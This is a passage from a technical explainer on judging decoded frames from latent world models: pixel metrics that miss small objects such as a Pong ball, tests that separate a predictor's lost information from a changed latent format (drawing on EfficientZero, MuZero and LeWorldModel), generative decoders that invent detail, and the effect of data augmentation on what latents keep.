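$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (D(z)_i - o_i)^2$$

The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value $L$:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

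A higher PSNR is better. Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB, and dividing it by ten adds 10 dB. For a single frame, PSNR adds no information beyond the MSE. Over many frames, the average PSNR can give a different result from the average MSE, because a few nearly perfect frames have a very high PSNR and can pull up the mean.

*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window $x$ in the true frame and the matching window $y$ in the decoded one,

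$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable where a window is nearly uniform. Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. Blur reduces a window's variance, so SSIM often penalises blur more clearly than MSE does.

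### How a frame without its ball scores 30 decibels

A simplified Pong screen is a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels with a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels at a random place, where black is 0 and white is 1. A decoder that always draws a black frame gets only 4 of the 4,096 pixels wrong, so its MSE is about 0.001 and its PSNR is 30.1 dB. That score looks good even though the decoder leaves out the ball, the only thing that varies between frames. The average SSIM is also high, at about 0.98, because with windows of 7 by 7 pixels and a ball away from the edges, only 64 of the 3,364 windows touch the ball and the others match the true frame exactly.

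| Decoded frame | MSE | PSNR | MSE in an 8 × 8 window around the true ball | Ball's position in the decoded frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ball | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB | 0.0625 | None found |
| Ball one pixel too far left | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB | 0.0625 | Off by 1 pixel |
| Ball far from its true place | 0.00195 | 27.1 dB | 0.0625 | Off by many pixels |

A ball that is one pixel off scores the same as no ball, because two white pixels are missing and two others are wrongly white. A ball in a completely wrong place scores worse than no ball.

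If the latent contains nothing about the ball, the ideal squared-error decoder spreads the ball over the whole screen, giving each pixel a brightness of about 0.001. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 255 steps, so 0.001 rounds to zero and the picture looks black. Blur is therefore a useful sign of missing information when an object is large or has only a few possible positions, but a small object that could be anywhere disappears from the picture.

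Learning to draw the ball can also lower the decoder's training loss by at most 0.001, so the decoder may not learn to draw it even if the latent contains its position. Networks trained to predict Atari screens pixel by pixel have had the same problem. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015) reports difficulty with the bullets in Space Invaders and attributes it to the weak error signal from small objects. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), the most common failure involved very small but important objects, such as bullets. Yet in some cases that model predicted Pong correctly down to every pixel, so small objects can be learned.

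Giving the ball's pixels more weight in the decoder's loss can help the decoder learn to reproduce them, but its best output is then no longer a plain average of the possible frames. If a pixel is white with probability $p$ and errors on white pixels count $w$ times as much, the brightness that minimizes the expected loss is $wp/(wp + 1 - p)$. With $p$ = 0.001 and a weight of 1,000, a decoder with no information about the ball would output a mid-grey screen.

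A ball may also disappear before the model predicts anything. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of whether video models have learned basic physics, includes decoded frames from the video model Cosmos. After a few frames, the reconstruction of the input no longer showed a small ball properly, although the ball was still visible in the input. It did not reappear in the predicted frames. The paper speculates that the part of Cosmos that compresses the video drops small objects.

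Larger objects can also be in the wrong place without raising the error much. *Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of one latent predictor with the same frozen decoder. Given the first frame and a goal image, each version predicted 64 frames of a robot moving objects. On the five hardest recordings, the version with the lowest pixel error had some of the worst motion. The object stayed almost still and then jumped, with 31 to 45% of all frame-to-frame change falling in three steps, compared with about 10% in the real recordings. When the timing of a movement is uncertain, the average over possible futures is blurred and nearly static, so a predictor that moves things less can get a better score.

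In a larger test, fading the first frame into the true last one scored 22.0 dB, while the best version of the predictor reached 19.8 dB. The fade had the advantage of using the correct final frame, but it showed the moving object as semi-transparent and never showed the robot grasping it. A decoder's score is easier to interpret alongside simple baselines like this. For Pong, useful baselines are the average training frame and a copy of the rollout's starting frame.

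### Measuring the object instead of the frame

The simplest remedy is to measure the error only around the object. In an 8 by 8 window around the true ball, a missing ball raises the MSE to 4/64, or 0.0625, and lowers the PSNR to 12 dB. However, this window misses a second, false ball elsewhere in the frame. If the ball's position is unknown, the researcher can restrict the score to the parts of the frame that move. Mathieu and colleagues did this because static pixels are trivial to predict. Even in the moving areas, copying the last input frame scored better for the next frame (28.6 dB) than their network trained with squared error (27.6 dB).

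As the table shows, the window error still cannot distinguish a missing ball from a slightly misplaced one, but reading the ball's position from the decoded frame can. For Pong, a short program could find the brightest 2 by 2 block and measure its distance from the true ball, reporting "no ball" if nothing is bright enough. Chen, Li and colleagues tracked the manipulated object in decoded frames by searching each frame for a small image of it. The original predictor never moved the object. After retraining with a loss on latents only, it did, but 68% of the movement happened in three steps. A frame that averages several possible positions can mislead such a program, because the centre of four faint balls may be somewhere the ball could never be. Recording the brightness of the match as well as its position helps to catch this.

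Automatic readings also need a test on frames where the object was never present. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) estimated the presence of a hidden ball from the reconstructions of VideoMAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches of a video. VideoMAE's training target rescales each patch by its own brightness and contrast, so a uniform ball looks much like a uniform background. As a result, the method gave a probability of 0.73 to 1.00 that a plain ball was present even when it had never been visible. Using a checkered ball removed the problem. The estimates then depended strongly on the ball's size. For a ball 32 pixels wide, the estimated probability was 1.00 in the first two-frame step, 0.93 in the second and 0.13 in the third. For a 16-pixel ball it began at 0.40, and for smaller balls it was zero throughout.

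A state probe trained on the same latents can test whether they contain the ball's position without generating an image. If the probe predicts the ball's coordinates accurately on held-out episodes but the decoded frame shows no ball, the latent contains the position and the decoder has failed to use it. If both fail, the position may be missing from the latent or hard to extract.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) add a retrieval test in *Simple, Good, Fast* to check whether a decoded frame can be matched to its original. They applied it to a diagnostic decoder for SGF, their decoder-free world model for Atari games. They encoded and decoded a frame, calculated the MSE between the result and every real frame in the replay buffer (the agent's store of past experience), and checked whether the original was among the $k$ closest. They averaged the results over 512 frames. They consider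 the results for $k = 5$ or $10$ more informative than those for $k = 1$ because many stored frames are nearly or exactly identical.

This test would reveal that the ball is missing. A black picture is equally far from every stored frame, so with 5,000 different frames the original would be among the closest ten only 0.2% of the time. The test can also detect information too faint to see. If the decoder draws the ball in the right place at a tenth of full brightness, the squared error is 3.24 for the true frame and 4.04 for a frame with the ball elsewhere, so the true frame ranks first.

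In a full Pong game, however, the bats and the score may identify the frame even if the ball is missing. The researcher can prevent this by comparing the decoded frame only with frames that differ in the ball's position. Comparing it with one random alternative at a time makes the test much too easy. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, calculated that such a test can reach 75% accuracy even if the picture shows only which of two equally common categories the original belongs to. If half the Pong frames show 0–0 and half show 1–0, a decoder that recovers only the score will reach 75%, because the test always picks the correct frame when the alternative shows the other score and picks it half the time when both show the same score.

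SGF's retrieval test covers encoded latents and uses the replay buffer, which also supplies the model's training data. Testing on held-out episodes would be stricter, and decoding a predicted latent and searching for the true later frame would extend the test to the predictor. Robine and colleagues show decoded 30-step rollouts from their predictor in Kung Fu Master, Ms Pacman and Seaquest. Each latent represents four successive frames, and colours mark what changed between them. The researchers conclude from these pictures that the model can run for 30 steps without notable errors building up. The pictures show that the latents had not collapsed and that the rollouts still looked like the games, but only a count over many rollouts could show how often a small enemy or bullet disappeared.

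### Sharp detail from generative decoders

Some decoders avoid blur by learning to produce realistic images. A *diffusion* decoder starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the latent. An *adversarial* decoder trains against a second network that learns to distinguish the decoder's pictures from real frames. Both kinds of training discourage an averaged picture, because real frames don't contain four faint balls. Where the latent does not determine a detail, the decoder fills in a plausible one.

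In the example with four possible heights, an ideal generative decoder draws one sharp ball at a height chosen at random. Three quarters of the time it picks the wrong height and gets 8 pixels wrong, so its average squared error is 6, twice the blurred picture's 3. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that, generally, sampling at random from all images compatible with the input gives perfectly realistic results with exactly twice the lowest possible MSE, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. They also trained a network to remove noise from images of handwritten digits, and its results became sharper but less accurate as they gave the adversarial loss more weight. A generative decoder can therefore have a lower PSNR than a plain one even though both receive the same information.

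*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an example of lost detail from enlarging low-resolution pictures. Buildings in good and bad condition could produce nearly the same small picture, so no decoder could determine their condition from it alone. But removing a group of houses changed the small picture noticeably, so any decoder consistent with the original small picture would draw a similar structure there. To check a world model in the same way, one can encode two realistic frames that differ only in the ball. If their latents are identical, any difference between the balls in the two decoded pictures comes from the decoder's random choices.

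Comparing several samples from one latent helps separate what the latent determines from what the decoder adds. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) did this for I-JEPA, which predicts the latents of a hidden part of an image. A diffusion decoder, based on the design in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), produced several pictures from the same predicted latent with different random noise. The back of a bird or the top of a car appeared in the correct pose each time, while fine details and the background varied. The paper concludes that the latent contains only the features common to all the samples. However, the predictor's output vectors were averaged into one before decoding, which may have removed some of the details that varied.

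Samples can also agree for other reasons. If the bats were the same colour in every training frame, every sample will show that colour, whatever the latent contains. Samples can also agree by chance. If the ball has four equally likely heights, two random samples match 25% of the time, but five all match only 0.4% of the time. Finally, some adversarial decoders have no random input, so they draw the same ball every time they receive the same latent, even if the latent doesn't specify its position. Mathieu and colleagues, for example, found no difference between training their adversarial network with and without noise, and presented the results without it. For such decoders, it is better to train several from different random starting weights and compare their outputs.

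Researchers should show all the samples or choose among them at random, because picking the best ones can mislead. Shirakawa and colleagues showed this with a method that uses a diffusion model to turn brain scans into pictures. They shuffled the scan data across the test images, which should have destroyed any information about each image. They then generated five pictures per image and kept the one most similar to the original. Many of the selected pictures still looked convincing.

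### Selected pictures judged by eye

The NE-Dreamer pictures from the maze tasks also depend on selection, though not on picking the best of several random samples. Bredis and colleagues circled in green the objects that stayed visible with NE-Dreamer, and in red those that faded with Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, but they give no error values for these frames.

In the sequences shown, a decoder could recover the important object from NE-Dreamer's latents over several steps, while the decoders for the other two agents could not do so consistently. This fits NE-Dreamer's much higher scores on the four maze tasks, which require memory, and its training method, which trains latents to predict what comes next. But a few marked sequences cannot show how often objects fade for each agent, and the fading may come from the decoder rather than the latents. If each decoder was trained on its own agent's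 recordings, NE-Dreamer's decoder may also have had more frames containing the object, making it easier to learn to draw.

Researchers could test this impression by counting how often the object survives decoding in held-out episodes. For every real frame in which the object is visible, a detector or a person who doesn't know which agent produced the picture could record whether the decoded frame shows it too. They could then compare the share of successes, and the number of steps before the object first disappears, across the five training runs of each agent. Repeating the count on frames without the object would show how often a decoder draws it anyway. Even a modest sample would be much more informative than a few chosen sequences. If one decoded frame is chosen at random from each of 60 episodes and all 60 show the object, the true failure rate is probably below about 5%, at 95% confidence.

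## When predicted latents do not decode: lost information or a changed format

A decoder can reconstruct the current frame well from its encoded latent and still fail on the latent predicted for the next frame. The predictor may have lost the information, or it may have kept it in a format that the decoder was not trained to decode. A bad reconstruction alone does not show which happened.

### The EfficientZero experiment

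Ye and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021 while investigating why EfficientZero, their variant of MuZero, depended so heavily on its consistency loss. Without that loss, its average score on 26 Atari games fell from 194% of the human level to 88%, and its Pong score fell from 20.1 points to −1.5.

Researchers trained a model with and without a consistency loss, froze all its parameters and added a decoder. The decoder had the encoder's layers in reverse order, with deconvolutions in place of convolutions. They then decoded the current latent and the five latents that the predictor computed after it. The decoder reconstructed the current frame well in both versions. With the consistency loss, it also produced recognisable frames from all five predicted latents. Without the loss, it could not reconstruct the frames from the predicted latents.

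Whether a predicted latent decodes can depend on what the decoder was trained on. The paper describes the decoder's task as recovering $o_t$ from the encoder's output, $s_t$, and presents decoding predicted latents as a use of the trained decoder. The decoder therefore seems to have been trained only on encoded latents, which would make predicted latents a new kind of input for it.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to "distributional shifts" between the encoder's latents and the predictor's. They say the consistency loss reduces this shift and also gives the predictor more to learn from. Reducing the shift would change the format of the predicted latents, while better training could also change how much information they contain. Their evidence, a figure of decoded frames without error values, is consistent with either effect.

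The predictor network adds its input latent to its own output, so the current frame's content passes through unless later layers overwrite it. This makes it somewhat less likely that all the information is lost at the first step. But another block of layers follows the addition, and the training loss on reward, value and policy doesn't require that block to preserve the picture.

### A latent with two slots

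Suppose that a latent has only two numbers and that the only thing that varies in the frame is the height $x$ of a ball. The encoder puts the height in the first slot and the predictor puts it in the second:

$$z = (x, 0), \qquad \hat{z} = (0, x)$$

A decoder trained on encoded latents learns to draw the ball at the height in the first slot. If the ball is at height 40, the encoded latent is (40, 0) and the picture is correct. The predictor swaps the two slots, so the predicted latent is (0, 40) and the decoder draws the ball at height 0, as it would for any other predicted latent. A new decoder trained on predicted latents learns to use the second slot and draws the ball at exactly 40. The swap loses no information because it is reversible.

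Now suppose the predictor outputs (0, 0) every time. The old decoder draws the same picture as before, with the ball at height 0, but this time a new decoder can do no better than a smear over all possible heights.

A real decoder would probably fail less neatly. If it computes the height as $au + bv$ from the two slots $u$ and $v$, training sets $a$ to 1 but leaves $b$ at its random starting value, because encoded latents always have $v = 0$. If $b$ happens to be 0.3, the decoder draws the ball at height 12. A latent with hundreds of numbers can have many such unused directions, and when a rollout moves into them, the decoded pictures depend on weights that training never set.

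Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, found a pattern that fits this account. Their models forecast a chaotic equation whose state is a curve sampled at 64 points. They trained the standard decoder on encoded latents and one-step predictions. As the latent grew from 16 to 48 numbers, the time until the decoded forecast reached a fixed error fell from 3.00 to 2.27 units. When they also trained the model to decode long rollouts correctly, that time instead rose with latent size, from 4.20 to 5.67 units.

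That extra loss also trained the encoder and predictor, so better rollouts explain part of the gain. To examine the decoder separately, Shah and Shrestha compared predicted latents equally far from the encoded latent of the true state. At a distance of 0.3, where 1 is the typical distance between unrelated states, the standard decoder had an error of 0.38 and the one trained on rollouts had an error of 0.28. The decoder had therefore improved at decoding displaced latents, but the experiment does not show how much of the total gain this explains.

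### Why a model can end up with two formats

MuZero uses the same small network to compute values from encoded latents at the start of a rollout and from predicted latents after that. Sharing this network does not necessarily force the two kinds of latent into a common format. In the two-slot example, a network that adds the slots gets $x$ from either kind. The pixel decoder in that example fails because it was trained on only one kind.

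de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, observed such a separation directly. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with latents of four numbers. For one successful run, they encoded every observation. They then encoded only the first observation and let the predictor compute the rest from the same actions. Both paths represent the same drive, yet the predicted latents lay in a completely different region from the encoded ones. They saw this repeatedly in other experiments and note that no term in MuZero's loss holds the paths together. A separate region is what a changed format would look like, but the distance alone does not show whether the predicted latents still determine where the car is.

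EfficientZero's consistency loss does not strictly require a common format either. It passes both latents through a projector network, then passes the predicted side through another network before comparing the results. A projector that responds only to the sum of the two slots would give the same output for (40, 0) and (0, 40). However, the decoded frames show that the formats were close enough for the decoder to work.

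Whether a changed format harms the model depends on what uses the latents next. MuZero's value network trains on predicted latents, so it can adapt to their format. LeWorldModel's planner instead looks for actions whose predicted latent is close to the encoded latent of a goal picture. If the goal is a ball at height 40, its latent is (40, 0), and the squared distance from a predicted latent $(0, x)$ is

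$$(40 - 0)^2 + (0 - x)^2 = 1600 + x^2$$

This is smallest at $x = 0$, so the planner would send the ball to height 0 regardless of the goal, even though the predicted latents give its height exactly.

Models of this kind avoid the problem by training each predicted latent to match the encoded one. This training also justifies the usual practice of training a decoder on encoded latents and applying it to rollouts, as in the LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 examples. *DINO-WM* (2024) trains its decoder this way, separately from the predictor. The model performed worse when the decoder's loss also trained the predictor.

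### A test with four outcomes

To distinguish a changed format from lost information, a researcher can use the pair of decoders recommended earlier: decoder E, trained on encoded latents, and decoder P, trained on predicted ones. Applying each decoder to both kinds of latent in held-out episodes gives four scores. Three of them are enough to separate the main cases:

| Encoded latents, decoder E | Predicted latents, decoder E | Predicted latents, decoder P | Likely meaning |
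|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The predictor kept the content in the encoder's format |
| Good | Poor | Good | The content is present in another format, or decoder P works it out itself |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The predictor lost the content, or nothing could have predicted it |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The encoder left the content out, or both decoders are too weak |

"Good" and "poor" should refer to a particular object, such as the ball, and a particular number of steps, because a rollout may keep the bats in the encoder's format while it loses information about the ball.

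The remaining score comes from applying decoder P to encoded latents. In the two-slot example, P fails because it uses the second slot, which is zero in encoded latents. Suppose instead that the predictor leaves the height in the first slot but fills the second with irrelevant numbers, so that the latent for height 40 might be (40, 17). Decoder E was trained only on latents whose second slot is zero, so it may misplace the ball. Decoder P has learned to ignore that slot, so it works on both encoded and predicted latents. This pattern suggests that the format is mostly intact and that the predictor has added irrelevant variation in directions the encoder does not use.

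On predicted latents, decoder P should do at least about as well as decoder E, because it could have learned the same weights. If P does clearly worse, that points to a fault in the test, and P needs more data or longer training. Starting P from E's finished weights makes this problem less likely.

Ye and colleagues' experiment provides the scores for the first two columns. With the consistency loss, both scores were good. Without it, the encoded latents decoded well but the predicted ones did not. This result is consistent with either a changed format or lost content. Training a decoder on the frozen model's predicted latents would show which explanation fits better.

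A good score from decoder P needs a further check, because P may have learned the dynamics itself, as a direct decoder can when given only the starting latent and the actions. In the extreme case, the predictor only stores those inputs and P does all the forecasting. Under the table, this result would then look like a changed format, even though the model has not predicted anything.

One check is to train such a direct decoder for comparison. If it does as well as P, P's success says little about the predictor. A stricter check keeps decoder E frozen and trains only a linear map in front of it:

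$$D_E(A\hat{z} + b)$$

In the two-slot example, the matrix $A$ only has to swap the slots. For LeWorldModel's latent of 192 numbers, $A$ has 36,864 entries. A linear map can rotate, stretch or exchange features, but it cannot use a ball's position and speed to compute where the ball will be after several bounces. If a linear map closes most of the gap between the scores for encoded and predicted latents, the predictor has probably kept the content and changed its format. If only a full decoder succeeds, either the format change is more complicated or the decoder is doing some of the forecasting.

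Testing P at another depth helps show whether it reads the ball's current position from the latent. Suppose the predictor only repeats the starting latent and the ball always moves up 2 pixels per step. A decoder trained on step 10 will learn to add 20 pixels to the starting height, so at step 5 it will draw the ball 10 pixels too high. If the latent instead contained the current position, a decoder that read it would be right at both steps, as long as the format stayed the same along the rollout.

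### Decoded rollouts from MuZero

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* followed MuZero's rollouts for up to 20 steps in 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board) and three Atari games. The decoder was trained together with the model, on the encoded latent and the next five predicted ones. For the first five steps, it was therefore trained on the kind of latent it had to decode, like decoder P, but it had not trained on latents from 10 or 20 steps ahead.

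| Game | Frames decoded from encoded latents | Effect of a longer rollout | Effect of more search on play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones clear | Blurred by 20 steps | Stronger |
| Gomoku | Some blurred stones in wrong places | Blurred by 20 steps | Stronger |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score may blur | Weaker after thousands of simulations |
| Ms. Pacman | No moving object clear | Pacman, ghosts and score may blur | Weaker after thousands of simulations |
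| Pong | Ball blurred | Ball and score may blur | No change |

In Breakout, the ball is missing even from frames decoded without prediction, so its absence from the rollout is not evidence that the predictor failed.

The researchers also compared whole games by projecting the decoded frames onto a few main directions of variation. In the board games, the decoded frames followed the course of the real game even when the predictor had run from the opening move. In the Atari games, they did so for rollouts of five steps but not for rollouts from the start. The researchers suggest that this is because training covers only five steps. The decoder was also trained only on latents within that range, which may account for some of the decline.

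They conclude that the predictor learns better in visually simple games. Decoding is also simpler in those games. A Go position in this study consists of 1,458 zeros and ones marking stones and the player to move, whereas an Atari decoder has to produce 27,648 colour values.

The Atari pictures were much better than those in Ye and colleagues' figure. The Atari researchers think this may be because they gave the decoder's loss a high weight. A more basic difference is that Ye and colleagues froze the model before training their decoder, so the decoder could not change the latents. Their decoder also seems never to have been trained on predicted latents.

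MuZero can play well despite these errors because its search averages the estimated values of many predicted positions instead of relying on one distant latent. In Go, the value computed from a single predicted latent became less accurate with depth. The error of the average over 15 steps, which is about the average search depth at 400 simulations per move, was much smaller because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Averaging was not enough in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where play got worse when the search used thousands of simulations and so relied on deeper latents.

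The Gomoku search tree contained impossible positions, such as one in which White makes five in a row after Black has already won. The boards decoded from these positions were blurred, but here too the predicted values remained accurate, for about ten steps beyond the end of the game. The four-outcome test does not apply to these latents because no true frame exists for them.

When the researchers varied the decoder's weight in Breakout, better decoded frames also did not mean higher scores. The frames were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, but the highest score, 384, came from a model with a weight of 1. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* likewise found that MuZero performed about equally well with and without a reconstruction loss.

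### Accurate pictures from a planner that failed

Conversely, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses what matters for the reward. In 2026, researchers added a second level of planning to LeWorldModel and found that the decoded predictions were accurate but the system often failed at its task, though for a different reason.

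In their system, an upper predictor jumps up to 15 steps ahead, using the current latent and a "macro-action", 32 numbers that summarise a series of ordinary actions. The planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal and passes the predicted latents to the original LeWorldModel as subgoals. For Push-T goals 75 steps away, the system succeeded in at most 15.3% of attempts with ordinary search, compared with 18.0% for LeWorldModel alone.

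To check whether the latents had lost the scene, the researchers froze the model and trained a decoder, first on encoded latents and then on both kinds together. In the second stage, the error on predicted latents counted half as much as the error on encoded ones. On validation data the decoder scored as follows:

| Latent | Squared error | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.0040 | 36.89 dB | 0.9913 |
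| Predicted | 0.0097 | 33.08 dB | 0.9834 |

The first two columns of numbers are inconsistent if both use pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, an error of 0.0040 gives a PSNR of 24.0 dB, and an error of 0.0097 gives 20.1 dB. The reported PSNRs are 12.9 dB higher in both rows.

A constant gap points to a difference of scale. Image networks commonly receive pixels from which a mean has been subtracted and which have then been divided by a standard deviation for each colour. The standard values, listed for example in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026), are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Dividing a pixel by $\sigma$ multiplies its squared error by $1/\sigma^2$, so the average factor for equal errors in the three colours is

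$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{0.229^2} + \frac{1}{0.224^2} + \frac{1}{0.225^2}\right) \approx 19.6$$

A factor of 19.6 is 12.9 dB. Dividing the reported errors by 19.6 gives about 0.00020 and 0.00050, which match the reported PSNRs to within 0.1 dB. The squared error was therefore probably measured on normalised pixels and the PSNR on pixels converted back to the range from 0 to 1. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, an earlier two-level system, also trained its Push-T decoder with a squared-error loss on normalised pixels.

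Scaling is a better explanation than the other possible cause, which is averaging the PSNR over images instead of converting the average error to PSNR. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) also distinguishes these two calculations. If averaging were the cause, its effect would have to be almost equally large for encoded and predicted latents, and the agreement with the standard pixel scaling would be a coincidence.

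Whatever the scale, frames decoded from predicted latents had 2.4 times the squared error of those decoded from encoded latents, or 3.8 dB less PSNR. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, the 33.08 dB for predicted latents is equivalent to about 25 pixels being black instead of white, and the 36.89 dB for encoded latents to about 10. Most of the scene must therefore be right, although a very small object could still be missing.

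Because this decoder trained on both kinds of latent, the scores do not show whether the predictor kept the encoder's format. Scoring the predicted latents after the first training stage, when the decoder had trained only on encoded ones, would have tested that. A shared decoder can also perform worse than two separate ones. In one comparison by Shah and Shrestha, with a linear decoder and a 128-number latent, a separate decoder for rollouts roughly doubled how long the forecast stayed accurate, from 0.43 to 0.90 time units. With a stronger decoder and a smaller latent, the shared decoder did better.

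The planning failure came mainly from how the upper level generated subgoals, rather than from missing visual information. The lower level could reach well-chosen subgoals when they were encoded from real future frames. The decoder had been tested on predictions from recorded actions, but the planner could try macro-actions unlike any in the recordings, and some of these scored well under the model but produced poor subgoals. Keeping the search near macro-actions from the training data raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%. A decoder's score on recorded actions is therefore weak evidence about the latents a planner will find in an unrestricted search.

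Even with an accurate predictor, planning can also fail because of how the planner measures distance. *H-JEPA* (2026), which learns a separate latent space for each level of planning, tested this by keeping the predictor fixed and changing only the space in which the planner measured distance to the goal. The change improved success in a maze task but brought no clear benefit on Push-T, so the distance measure probably does not explain the failure above.

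### Predictor error, real randomness and decoder mismatch

Even with recorded actions, a wrong frame at step 10 can come from an error in the predictor, from a future that was not determined at step 0, or from a decoder that does not suit the predicted latent. Any of the three can put the ball in the wrong place, so they need separate tests.

Randomness is easiest to measure in a simulator, where the researcher can restore the state at step 0 and replay the same ten actions several times with different random seeds. As with the best decoder, the expected squared error of a decoded prediction is then the picture's squared distance from the average of the real frames at step 10, plus the variance among those frames. If the predictor's input does not indicate which future will occur, no improvement to the predictor or the decoder can remove the variance. If the replays are identical, the game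 was not random over those ten steps, but the future may still be unpredictable for the model, for example if the starting latent contains the ball's position but not its speed. In that case, even a large direct decoder will fail.

Randomness can also look like a changed format. Suppose the ball will be at height 10 or height 50 with equal probability, and the encoder stores the height as one number. A predictor trained with squared error outputs the average latent, 30. Decoder E then draws one sharp ball at height 30, where the ball can never be. Decoder P learns that either frame can follow this latent, so it draws two balls at half brightness, one at each possible height. For a ball of 2 by 2 pixels, the squared error is 8 for E's picture and 2 for P's. These scores resemble the row for a changed format, but the cause is a predictor that averages over an uncertain future. Replaying the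 real game distinguishes this case from a changed format.

Decoder mismatch is the likely cause if the future is repeatable and a linear map in front of decoder E corrects the picture. The way the error grows with prediction depth is weaker evidence but easier to check. A difference between the encoder's format and the predictor's usually causes errors from the first predicted step, whereas accumulated prediction errors start small. For EfficientZero without the consistency loss, the decoded frames failed at the first predicted step. A changed format is therefore plausible, but the predictor may also have lost the information at that step.

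If neither randomness nor the decoder explains the error, the predictor is the likely source. The next test is to restart the rollout from the real frame at step 9. If the ball is then correct at step 10, the predictor can handle that step, and small errors have added up over the longer rollout. If the ball is still wrong, the predictor fails on that particular step, perhaps because the ball hits a bat there.

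Comparing the decoded frame with the real frames just before and after step 10 can also reveal timing errors. If the decoded ball exactly matches the real ball at step 9, the timing is wrong, but the predictor may have the path right. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found regular spikes in MuZero's value and reward errors in Pong, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch in timing between predicted and real points.

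## How data augmentation changes what can be decoded

Many decoder-free models train on altered copies of their frames. EfficientZero and SGF, for example, randomly shift frames by a few pixels and vary their brightness. This can make a model more robust, but it can also remove details from the latent or make the latent appear to lack them.

Researchers can augment data at three points in a decoding experiment. Augmenting the model's training data influences what the latents contain. Augmenting the decoder's inputs, the frames that the frozen encoder turns into latents, changes which latents the decoder learns to decode. Augmenting the decoder's targets changes which picture counts as correct. These choices are independent, so a researcher can freeze a model trained on shifted frames and train its decoder only on original ones.

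### Why matching two views removes what differs between them

Suppose a loss compares the outputs of a network $g$ for two versions of one frame $o$, made by independent random augmentations $T_1$ and $T_2$. The expected squared distance between the outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(T_1 o) - g(T_2 o) \rVert^2 = 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Var}\big(g_i(T o)\big)$$

The loss is twice the variance that the augmentation causes in the output, so it is zero only if every version of the frame gives the same output. In a world model, one of the two outputs is a prediction $p$ made from the frame at step $t$, and the other comes from the real next frame. With bars for averages over the augmentations, the loss becomes

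$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(T_1 o_t) - g(T_2 o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{p} - \bar{g} \rVert^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(g_i)$$

A random shift that affects either output therefore raises the loss. The predictor can't compensate, because it has no information about the next frame's shift. If both frames always received the same shift, the loss would no longer penalize encoding it, since the predictor could pass it on.

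*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) makes a similar argument for DINO, an image encoder trained without labels. DINO's loss is the cross-entropy between the output distributions for two views of an image. For a given target distribution, the loss is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best outputs stay the same when the views differ in colour and contrast.

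A constant output would also satisfy a matching loss, so the result depends on what prevents collapse. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what remains in that case. They call whatever the augmentation never changes *content*, and whatever it may change *style*. Their encoder outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables, and it minimises

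$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is an augmented version of the image $x$, and the entropy $H$ is largest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. They proved that the best encoder keeps all the content and none of the style. Roughly, this is because any trace of style would make the two outputs differ, and dropping content would leave the outputs less evenly spread. The proof assumes, among other things, that every style variable has some chance of changing and that each image corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style.

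Style can still be decoded in practice. When the encoder had more output numbers than there were content variables, it used the spare ones for style, because this increases the entropy. Style is also predictable to the extent that it depends on content. In artificial data, a probe explained at most 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent, but 80% when they were correlated and style depended causally on content. A decoder could use the same dependence to draw a detail that the latent does not encode separately.

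von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders with eight output numbers on rendered images of 3D objects. The table shows how well probes could read several properties from those numbers. For the object's class it gives a classifier's accuracy, where guessing among the seven classes would score 0.14. For the other properties it gives the share of variation explained.

| Augmentation in training | Class | Object's position | Object's hue | Background hue |
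|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large random crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

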